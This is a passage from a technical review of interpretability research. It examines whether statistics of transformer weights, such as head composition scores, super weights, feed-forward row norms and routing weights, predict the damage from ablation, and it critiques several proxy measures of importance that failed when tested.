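| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is clearest in GPT-2 medium. The five heads with the strongest induction attention hardly matter, but the rest of their community matters a great deal, while random heads do not. In this case, analyzing the weights identified an important group of heads that could not have been found from attention patterns alone.

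The other models provide weaker evidence. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing the community. In GPT-2 large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the damage was not specific to copying. (A figure above 100% means the second copy became harder to predict than the first.) In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and the layer-matched control had to include 222 of them. The size-matched control avoids this overlap, but its heads come from different layers, so depth could explain the difference in damage.

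### Does stronger coupling mean greater importance?

None of these ablations tests whether coupling strength ranks heads or pairs by importance. In the closest test, the paper ranked neurons by their total squared coupling into the five induction heads, then ablated the highest-ranked ones. In GPT-2 small, the top 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) accounted for 19.5% of the copying gain, compared with 0.1% for matched random sets. In Pythia-160m, the figures were 37.1% and 5.1%.

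This is good evidence that the list is enriched in neurons that matter, but not that it ranks them in the correct order. In GPT-2 small, the first 100 neurons destroyed 0.6% of the gain, the next 200 added 2.8 points and the next 700 added 16.1. The effect per hundred neurons therefore grew further down the list, from 0.6 points to 1.4 and then 2.3. Redundancy could produce this pattern even if the ranking were right.

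An experiment on directions in the residual stream supports the same conclusion. The paper summed each direction's coupling with every head and embedding matrix and selected the ten directions with the highest totals. In Pythia-160m, deleting the top two destroyed 46% of the copying gain, while deleting the two that carried the most information about position relative to information about tokens destroyed 95.8%. Total coupling narrowed the set of candidates, but picking the right pair required knowledge of the task. For Pythia models, measuring position information also requires running the model. Deleting that pair damaged more than copying, since it raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 nats, enough to make the model unusable.

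The earlier paper *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small didn't reliably have higher raw scores than random pairs. It studied the task of working out which of two people receives something, in which "inhibition" heads steer a later "mover" head, 9.9, away from the wrong name. Splitting each inhibition head's OV operator into singular directions and scoring each direction separately made the signal much clearer. One direction of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

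They then compared coupling with singular values as a guide to importance. They measured head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one, which was about 0.7 in the intact model. When they kept only the direction of each inhibition head that coupled most strongly with head 9.9, the difference was still about 0.3. When they kept only the direction with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. Knowing that head 9.9 reads the inhibition heads' output therefore helped a lot, but they knew this from earlier ablation studies.

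Strong coupling can still have little effect on a given task. One direction of head 8.3 also stood out for its coupling with head 9.9, but removing that direction changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suspect that head 8.3 helps find relevant words in other kinds of text, but their evidence is tentative.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested the raw score more systematically in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as having a known role, mostly in the same naming task, ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by score, and checked whether labelled heads came near the top. Their measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The composition score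 averaged 0.265 over the three types of connection, barely better than chance.

An alternative measure, the projection kernel, did better, averaging 0.395. It ignores singular values and compares only the subspaces that two heads use, by adding up the squared cosines between their best-matched directions. It also beat the composition score on average in two other small models. Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well ($\rho$ between 0.84 and 0.89), but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting extreme pairs causes some of that fall, but the two lists of strongest connections still differ considerably, so a map drawn from them would depend on the measure used.

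This isn't a test of importance either, because the labels describe a head's role in a task, not how much damage removing it would do. For example, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 4.7 overlaps strongly with many earlier and later heads, which makes it look like a hub. But it mostly attends to its own position, so it may just pass on information that the residual stream would carry anyway, and they didn't ablate it to find out.

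### Interference weights

Strong connections can also arise by accident. Suppose a model has to store three tokens in a two-dimensional stream, using directions 120 degrees apart. Each token then contributes 1 to its own output score and −0.5 to each of the other two, whether or not those negative contributions are useful. Real models have far more tokens and features than dimensions, so they can't avoid such side effects.

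In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic measured these side effects in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the model's matrices to get a "virtual weight" for each direct connection, such as how much one input token raises the score of one output token. They also replaced the feed-forward layer's neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret. The expanded model has 331 million virtual weights. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

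For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, in either direction. For a weight $w$ that feeds output token $j$, it is

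$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. Like the pruning scores from Optimal Brain Damage onwards, this multiplies a squared weight by a term that depends on data. Suppose one weight from an active token has a size of 3 and feeds an output with a probability of 0.0001, while another has a size of 1 and feeds an output with a probability of 0.2. Their effectiveness is about 0.00045 and 0.08, so the smaller weight has nearly 180 times the effect.

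Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, which makes it a signed measure of behavioural importance. For the same kind of weight, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big],$$

where $t$ is the correct token and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 when $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the second term is always zero. The first is negative for a positive weight, so removing the connection can only lower the loss. Its effectiveness is also about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low.

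Weight size did not reliably distinguish useful connections from interference, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful and led to sensible continuations, but those of a feature that responds mainly to French word endings led to Arabic characters and were ineffective or harmful.

The formula for effectiveness helps explain why size is a poor guide. Among the connections from "IN" to output tokens, the median weight is about a third as large as the largest, which becomes about a ninefold difference when squared. But the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the maximum, so most of that range must come from the data.

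Effectiveness was a better guide than size to which virtual weights could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights by size raised the loss far more at every level of pruning. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. But effectiveness isn't a weight statistic, since Turner and colleagues estimated it from about 537 million tokens of text.

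Most harmful weights do little harm. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and roughly 40% were harmful, but the total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Keeping the most helpful 2.4% of the weights would preserve an estimated 90% of the benefit, assuming the effects are additive.

A single tiny model can't show how common interference is in larger ones. Turner and colleagues do cite a finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, that many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They scored connections between individual tokens and features, not between whole heads. A composition score combines the alignment of two heads over all their directions, including directions that no real text uses together, so both interference and useful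 connections can raise it. Ablating strongly and weakly coupled pairs from the same layers would help show how often interference raises the score.

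## Extreme rows and weights in feed-forward layers

In some language models, removing one particular weight from a feed-forward layer does far more damage than removing thousands of larger weights. That weight produces an enormous value in the residual stream. Researchers have since studied whole rows of feed-forward matrices to test whether such extreme components can be identified from the weights, and whether the most extreme ones matter most.

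### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one of these weights in the down matrix of an early layer of Llama-7B. They called it a super weight and compared removing it with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| Weights removed | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
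|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest others | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight matters because its input is also extreme. To find it, Yu and colleagues run a single prompt through the model and look for a down matrix whose input and output each contain an unusually large value. The positions of those values in the input and output give the weight's column and row. They delete the weight and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk. They call this method data-free because it needs no dataset, but it requires running the model, so it isn't a weight statistic.

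The large output then stays in the residual stream through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored this one activation, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so losing the activation explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on more models. They list coordinates from Yu and colleagues for five models, and zeroing between one and six super weights ruined text prediction in all five. In OLMo-1B, for example, perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951. In five other models, zeroing the two weights with the largest magnitudes instead barely changed perplexity.

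This suggests that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights, but the two methods were tried on different models, and the second group may not contain any super weights. The paper is also inconsistent about how the weights in OLMo were found. Its methods section describes locating them by magnitude, while its results list them as coordinates from Yu and colleagues. If they were located by magnitude, that method worked in two models. The comparison within Llama-7B is better evidence because it holds the model fixed.

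*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking neurons in the up matrix, the gate matrix or the attention layers never caused a collapse. But masking a neuron in the up matrix also removes its input to the down matrix. If that neuron feeds a super weight, the damage should be severe, so the experiments may not have masked the neurons that matter.

### A norm for each output row

Each row of the down matrix writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Its entries show how strongly that coordinate draws on each neuron, but not what the neurons respond to. A fuller statistic combines the row with the neurons' own weights. Let $d_{ki}$ be entry $i$ of row $k$, and let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the gate and up rows of neuron $i$, written as column vectors. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so when the gate values that matter are large and positive,

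$$\text{output}_k = \sum_i d_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^{\top}x)\,(u_i^{\top}x) \;\approx\; x^{\top} U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i d_{ki}\, g_i u_i^{\top}.$$

The operator $U_k$ stays the same if a neuron's up row doubles and its down column halves, so it doesn't depend on how scale is divided between them, which is one of the arbitrary choices that affect the separate matrices. Its norm has to include interactions between neurons. Suppose two neurons have the same gate row, $(1,0)$, opposite up rows, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and equal weights of 1 in the down row. Their contributions cancel, so $U_k$ is zero, but adding the squared norms of the two terms separately would give 2.

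Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, computed these norms for every row in Llama 2 7B. Exceptionally large norms occurred only in the few layers that create or cancel giant activations, and in exactly the coordinates where those activations appear. One of these layers is the second, where Yu and colleagues had found the model's super weight. In the same coordinates, the symmetric part of $U_k$ had one eigenvalue far larger than the others, so the row responds strongly to a single input direction. In this model, the rows that write giant activations can therefore be located from the weights alone.

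A model doesn't need giant activations to predict text well, though. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also describes 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. One alternative reduced the largest activation from 3,818 in the standard version to 92, with nearly the same perplexity (10.0, compared with 10.1). As with Li's antisymmetric heads, a trained model can depend on a component that a differently trained model doesn't need.

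### One extreme row in each of 22 models

*Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested whether these row statistics predict damage. The study covered ten text decoders, which predict the next token; six text encoders, which fill in hidden tokens; and six models trained on DNA sequences (four decoders and two encoders).

Tzanakakis and colleagues chose one row in each model by its activations. For most models, they ran a short sample through the network and recorded each row's largest output. They divided this by the median for all rows in the layer to get the row's activation ratio, which had to be at least 5 for the row to qualify. For six models, they kept rows from an earlier selection, including three rows with published super weights. They fixed all the choices before measuring any damage. In all 20 models that they checked, the chosen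 row still had the largest activation in its layer on each of 24 new inputs, so the chosen rows weren't specific to the original samples.

They then halved or zeroed each row, one at a time, and measured the relative change in the model's loss on its own training task. For comparison, they did the same to five random rows from the same layer and to the five rows with the largest norms of $U_k$, not counting the chosen row.

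| Result | Row halved | Row zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen row does more damage than the median random row | 18 of 22 models | 20 of 22 models |
| Median difference from random rows, in percentage points of loss | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Chosen row does more damage than the median high-norm row | 20 of 22 models | 19 of 22 models |
| Median effect of high-norm rows on loss | +0.035% | +0.110% |

If the chosen rows were no different from random ones, each would have an even chance of beating the median of its five controls. This would happen in at least 20 of 22 models only about once in 16,500 tries. Several models come from the same families, so they aren't fully independent, but the enrichment is still convincing.

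The size of the effect is much less consistent. In half the models, zeroing the chosen row raised the loss by less than one percentage point more than zeroing a random row did, but in a few the increase was catastrophic. The 95% interval for the median difference runs from 0.61 to 111.78 points because resampling the 22 models sometimes puts the median among those few.

Tzanakakis and colleagues give the full range of effects as −0.79% to +698.87%, but they also report that zeroing the chosen row in DNABERT-2, a DNA encoder, lowered the loss by 13.2%. That decrease falls outside the range, so the two results can't describe the same measurement. The choice of row in DNABERT-2 is also fragile, because the row's activation ratio falls from about 153 to about 1 if the input omits the special tokens that normally mark its beginning and end.

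### What the high-norm controls show

In 21 of the 22 models, the chosen row had the largest norm in its layer. A researcher who knew which layer to examine could therefore have found the same row from its norm, without activations, in all but one model. The high-norm controls, which were selected by weights alone, had tiny effects, and Tzanakakis and colleagues conclude that ranking rows by weight magnitude doesn't recover the ones that matter. This is true of the controls, but it understates how well the norm did once the layer was known.

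The controls were the rows with the next-largest norms, but their median norm was only 21.7% of the chosen row's. If damage grew with the square of the norm, a row at that median would do only about 5% of the chosen row's damage. The controls' small effects are therefore weak evidence about whether norm predicts damage among rows with similar norms.

The experiment also used activations to find the layer. A search by weights alone would have to compare rows across the whole model, and no one has run that search on all 22 models and then ablated the rows it found. The map of Llama 2 7B suggests it could work, though it would also find rows in a late layer that cancel giant activations.

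Concentration was less useful than norm for picking out the chosen row. Tzanakakis and colleagues measured it with the leading energy fraction of $U_k$. In every model, the chosen row was more concentrated than all five random rows, exceeding their average by a median of 0.935. But its median lead over the most concentrated of the five high-norm rows was only 0.014, and in seven models at least one high-norm row was more concentrated. A high leading energy fraction is common among a layer's highest-norm rows, most of which hardly matter.

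### Predicting the damage across models

Finding an important row is easier than predicting how much damage removing it will do. Across the 22 chosen rows, Tzanakakis and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between the damage from zeroing a row and each of two weight statistics: the row's leading energy fraction, and its norm divided by the median norm in its layer.

| Weight statistic | All 22 models | Ten text decoders |
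|---|---|---|
| Leading energy fraction | +0.074 ($p = 0.744$) | −0.333 ($p = 0.347$) |
| Norm relative to the layer | +0.441 ($p = 0.040$) | −0.042 ($p = 0.907$) |

The 95% interval for the first correlation is −0.391 to 0.513. A strong positive correlation between concentration and damage, such as 0.8, is therefore very unlikely across models like these. But a moderate correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 remains possible, as does a moderate negative one. The paper's description of the two as "essentially unrelated" fits the estimate, but the interval is too wide to establish it.

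The result for norm is also uncertain. Its correlation of 0.441 would be statistically significant on its own, but Tzanakakis and colleagues tested two statistics at two edit strengths and did not correct for multiple tests. When they halved the rows instead of zeroing them, the correlation fell to 0.348 ($p = 0.112$). Models in the full set also differ in their data (text or DNA) and training task (predicting the next token or filling in hidden tokens), so a 10% relative increase in loss may not mean the same thing in every model.

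Restricting the comparison to text decoders removes that problem but leaves only ten models. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.44 would usually go undetected. The estimate of −0.042 therefore doesn't rule out a relation between norm and damage, but the evidence for one is weak because the correlation disappears in the most comparable group.

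These correlations use only one row from each model, so they test whether models with more extreme rows depend more on those rows. They don't test whether norm ranks the rows within a model. All 22 rows are also already extreme. Suppose every ordinary row has a norm of 1 and does no damage, while the chosen rows have norms between 10 and 20 and do widely varying damage. Norm would then separate the chosen rows from ordinary ones perfectly, but could still have no correlation with damage among the chosen rows. The enrichment can therefore be real even if norm doesn't usefully estimate damage.

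### Ranking rows within one layer

To compare rows within a model, Tzanakakis and colleagues zeroed 36 rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a text decoder, and 36 in one layer of GENERator-EUK-3B, a DNA decoder. They picked rows across the whole range of activation ratios, so the experiment tests an activation statistic rather than a weight statistic. These are the Spearman correlations between activation ratio and damage:

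| Rows | GENERator-EUK-3B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | +0.454 | +0.625 |
| 21 with ratios below 5 | +0.040 | −0.584 |
| 15 with ratios of 5 or more | +0.639 | +0.975 |

The overall correlations combine two groups of rows that behave differently. Below the threshold, the ratio did not usefully predict damage. The correlation of −0.584 in SmolLM2 is statistically significant, but it concerns relative changes in loss of around 0.001%, which are too small to interpret. Above the threshold, higher ratios generally went with more damage. Tzanakakis and colleagues set the threshold in advance but decided to analyse the two groups separately only after seeing the results, so this pattern needs confirmation in other layers and models.

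Even a near-perfect ranking can give a poor idea of the damage. Three rows from SmolLM2 illustrate this:

| Row | Activation ratio | Rank by ratio | Increase in loss when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 3,181.7 | 1 | 698.9% |
| 749 | 358.6 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 161 | 63.5 | 4 | 287.2% |

Row 161 does 130 times as much damage as row 749 (287.2% versus 2.2%), although its activation ratio is less than a fifth as high. Rank correlation barely changes with such a mistake. If the second and fourth of 15 rows swap places and the others are in perfect order, the coefficient is still 0.986. The difference in damage would matter much more to someone who needed to know which rows were safe to delete.

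The norm of $U_k$ also puts these two rows in the wrong order. Row 749 has about three times the norm of row 161, and therefore roughly nine times the energy, but less than a hundredth of the effect. One pair of rows can't show how well norm ranks the whole layer, but this comparison avoids the problems of comparing different models.

The first study design kept only one row per model, so it would have missed row 161. The activation ratio can also be highest in the wrong layer. In OLMo-7B, zeroing the row with the highest ratio raised the loss by 2.4%, while zeroing the row in the preceding layer that contains a published super weight raised it by 111.8%.

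### Rows that matter in pairs

Tzanakakis and colleagues also zeroed the three SmolLM2 rows two at a time. If the rows acted independently, each joint effect would be roughly the sum of the two separate effects.

| Rows zeroed | Sum of separate increases in loss | Joint increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% |

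Removing row 161 alone ruins the model, but removing rows 161 and 749 together leaves it almost intact. An error in restoring the weights between tests could also produce this pattern, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code. Every value matched, and the order of removal made no difference.

Such a cancellation can occur when a later layer depends on the balance between two coordinates. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of two rows writes 2 to its own coordinate, and a later layer fails whenever the second value exceeds the first by more than 1. Removing the first row leaves 0 and 2, so the layer fails. Removing the second leaves 2 and 0, and removing both leaves 0 and 0, so the layer works either way. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that rows 161 and 749 are unusually well aligned, with a cosine of 0.395, but they don't propose a mechanism.

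Removing row 161 ruins the intact model but slightly lowers the loss if row 749 has already been removed. A statistic computed only from row 161 would be the same in both cases.

DNABERT-2 shows the opposite interaction. Zeroing one row in its ninth numbered layer raised the loss by 0.0218, and zeroing another in the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Zeroing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the two separate increases.

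To see how far such interactions extend, Tzanakakis and colleagues zeroed or halved various combinations of ten high-activation rows in DNABERT-2. They fitted one formula that gave each row a fixed effect and another that also included an effect for each of the 45 possible pairs. They then tested how well each formula predicted the damage from 20 combinations not used for fitting. The first formula explained 58% of the variance and the second 79% when the rows were zeroed. When the rows were halved, the figures were 52% and 89%. The pair described above had the largest interaction in both cases. A weight statistic that scores each row separately would miss these interactions, as the first formula does, even if it predicted every row's own effect perfectly.

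### Dependence on the input

A row can also owe nearly all its importance to one position in the input. The row chosen in GENERator-EUK-3B raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754 when Tzanakakis and colleagues removed its contribution everywhere. They then removed it only at certain positions:

| Positions where the row's contribution was removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.385 |
| All | 8.754 |
| First only | 8.722 |
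| All except the first | 6.386 |

The row therefore has almost all its effect on the special token that marks the start of the sequence. The first position also triggers giant activations in text models. In the seven models examined in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a giant activation when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Every text has a first token, so rows of this kind receive the input that activates them whatever the text is about, which makes them unusually favourable cases for weight statistics.

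Which neurons matter depends more on the subject matter of the text. In *Supernodes and Halos*, Cherilyn and Safaai (2026) scored each feed-forward neuron by half the average of $(u\,s)^2$, where $u$ is the neuron's output and $s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons in a layer typically had 58.7% of the layer's total score. Removing half of all neurons, including these, raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 800,000. Removing the same number while leaving these in place did far less damage. In their analysis, neither weight norms nor activation strength explained the scores.

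Which neurons made the top 1% depended heavily on the text. Cherilyn and Safaai compared the lists from Wikipedia articles, general web text, computer code and scientific papers. On average, two lists shared about 6% of the neurons that appeared in either, or about 16 of the 144 on each list. Sampling noise may explain some of the disagreement, but if most of it is real, a fixed list based on the weights could closely match at most one of the four.

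## Proxy measures of importance that failed when tested

Weight statistics are one quick substitute for ablation. Researchers have also judged importance by where a model attends, what a unit responds to, or how a score ranks the connections of an untrained network. Most of these proxies use activations, gradients or untrained weights, so their failures are only indirect evidence about statistics of trained weights. The failures still show how a plausible measure can go wrong, and in several cases the first test of the proxy was also flawed.

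### Attention weights as explanations

Papers often displayed attention weights as heat maps and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using models that read a text in both directions with a recurrent network and then combine its outputs with one attention layer. They compared each word's attention weight with the gradient of the prediction with respect to that word, and with the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. Across datasets, the average Kendall correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion.

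In simpler models that encode each word separately, the correlation with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. Some of that difference is built in. Let $\alpha_t$ be the attention weight of word $t$, $h_t$ the encoder's output at that position, and $\theta$ the weights that turn the average output into a prediction. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they computed gradients, so up to a factor shared by all words, the two gradients are

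$$\text{separate words: } \alpha_t\, \theta^{\top}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \text{recurrent: } \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta^{\top}\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

In the simpler models, attention is a factor in the gradient. In the recurrent models, each output also depends on the surrounding words, so a word with little attention can still matter through its neighbours' outputs.

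Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same score of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not this second test. A trained component computes the attention weights, so finding alternative weights for one text at a time doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Alternatives are also easy to find, because the average film review in the data has 179 tokens, whose weights only have to produce a single number.

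They then checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight. The F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for identifying diabetes patients from hospital records, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 for sorting newsgroup posts. Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence therefore came from a task that hardly required attention, since the newsgroup posts had produced their lowest correlations.

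Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the recurrent model. Weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention gave only 0.700, although on one of the four datasets they worked as well as the recurrent model's weights. Attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though they agree poorly with gradients and deletion. A statistic of a network's weights could likewise be clearly related to what the model learned but poor at ranking components by ablation damage.

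The attention an instruction receives can also be nearly the same whether or not the model follows it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a certain word. When the prompt strongly favoured the word, its mention in the instruction received an average of 0.011 of the attention if the model used the word anyway and 0.012 if it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, so attention could still have differed in a few of them.

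### Units that respond to one class

Some units in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, such as cats, which makes them look important for recognising it. The usual index of class selectivity compares a unit's average activation on its preferred class with its average on all the others:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}.$$

Like the eigenvalue ratio for copying, the index does not depend on scale. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and so does one that averages 0.06 and 0.02.

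*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the selectivity of feature maps, a measure based on their activations, with the damage caused by ablating them. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and each feature map applied one filter across the whole image. The Spearman correlation was −0.428, so the more selective maps tended to matter less. The paper also compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute weights in each filter. It used this norm as the standard because pruning research had found that it predicted a map's importance.

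Later results were mixed. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) used a different measure of importance and found that it was strongly related to selectivity in early layers, but that the relation weakened in later ones. It found no consistent relation on the much larger ImageNet dataset. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), another study confirmed the original result for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when many units were removed together. Redundancy may explain the conflict.

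Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, so Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their results as showing that networks don't need to learn selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. Li's penalty on the antisymmetric part of the QK operator had a similar outcome.

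### Causal tracing as a guide to editing

Causal tracing intervenes in the model instead of only observing it, which might make it seem more reliable. To trace a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, a researcher adds noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" until the model stops giving the right answer, then restores the original vectors one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to store the fact and therefore to be the best place to change it.

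*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where edits work best. It edited facts at different layers and measured how well each edit worked. Adding the tracing results to a regression that used only the choice of layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success, across several editing methods and definitions of success. Editing five layers at once, to match the number restored in tracing, didn't improve the agreement between tracing results and edit success.

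Tracing was most informative in the variant closest to the tracing procedure, where the edited model had to give the correct answer from the noisy version of the subject. The relation was weak even there. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about 3% of the variance, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments.

Tracing measures where restoring information is enough to recover the answer, and these results don't show that it does this incorrectly. Editing instead depends on whether new weights at a layer can override that answer. Similarly, a weight statistic that predicted ablation damage perfectly might still be a poor guide to which layer to fine-tune. The regression on layer alone helps avoid mistaking a shared dependence on depth for agreement between tracing and editing.

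### Pruning an untrained network

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four scores for identifying unnecessary weights before training, which would save a lot of computing time. SNIP and GraSP use gradients. SynFlow and weight magnitude need no training data, so they are similar to weight statistics, except that the weights are still random. All four scores beat random pruning, which suggested that they were identifying the right weights.

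To check whether the scores identified which individual weights matter, Frankle and colleagues kept the number of weights removed from each layer but shuffled which ones. Suppose a method removes 90 of 100 weights from one layer and 10 of 100 from another. The shuffled version removes the same numbers but picks the weights at random. If it works equally well, the score helps decide how many weights to remove from each layer, but not which ones. For all four methods, shuffling left accuracy the same or improved it, as did drawing new random starting values for the surviving weights.

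Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that reinitializing the weights or shuffling which ones are removed within a layer had little effect on the distribution of the surviving weights, so training starts from statistically similar values with or without these changes. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) used simple rules that required no data to set the fraction of weights to remove from each layer, then removed weights at random. These networks did as well as or better than those from existing methods that prune before training.

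Some methods do pass the shuffling test. Frankle and colleagues report that magnitude pruning passes it when applied after training, so the size of a trained weight carries information that the size of a random one doesn't. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a method that searches for a good set of weights to keep. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the sets it chose consistently outperformed shuffled versions, especially when few weights remained.

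A statistic of trained heads could predict importance only because its average differs between layers, so depth could confound it just as it could confound the power-law exponent.

### Routing weights

Newer architectures have other quantities that look like measures of importance. In Block Attention Residuals, a 2026 design, each attention or feed-forward layer takes a weighted mixture of earlier states instead of their plain sum, with weights that add up to one. A large mixing weight might seem to show that the model depends heavily on the corresponding state.

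Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 200 prompts that required it to look up a value in a short list. Javadov divided the sources into four groups, removed one group at a time, and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. The table gives each group's average share of the weight and how much the log-probability of the right answer fell when that group was removed.

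| Source | Share, attention layers | Fall | Share, feed-forward layers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Current block of layers | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older finished blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |

In both types of layer, the source with the largest share isn't the one whose removal does the most damage. In the feed-forward layers, the original token vectors have less than half the current block's share, but removing them has five times the effect. Javadov calls average share a misleading indicator of causal importance. That is true of effect sizes, but the rankings by share and by effect are similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8 within each type of layer. With only four groups, though, chance would produce a correlation at least that high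 one time in six.

The mismatch may arise partly because the share is averaged over the whole model, while nearly all the damage from removing the token vectors in feed-forward layers comes from the first third. A source's effect also depends on the size of its vectors and on how the layer responds to them. Similarly, a singular value is only one of the three factors that determine a direction's effect.

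A source's share of the routing weight can also correctly identify the important source when the routing weights contain nothing the model has learned, as happened in Javadov's control. The control was an ordinary model loaded into the new architecture with fixed routing weights, which placed 84% of the weight on the current block whatever the text. Removing that block lowered log-probability by 8.24, while removing any other source lowered it by no more than 0.02. The study covers one artificial task and one model of each kind, and both models chose the right answer from four options only a little more than half the time.

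### Selective heads that do little

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, examined a model that makes predictions from tables of numbers. They measured how selectively each head attends with normalised entropy,

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log F}\sum_{k=1}^{F} A_k \log A_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the attention to block $k$ of the table's columns and $F$ is the number of blocks. It is 0 when one block gets all the attention and 1 when all blocks get the same amount.

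Two heads in the same layer can have the same entropy but differ greatly in importance. On a task that required computing $ab + c$, two of the three heads in the first layer were equally selective, each with an entropy of 0.22. Ablating one had almost no effect, but ablating the other changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any head in a later layer.

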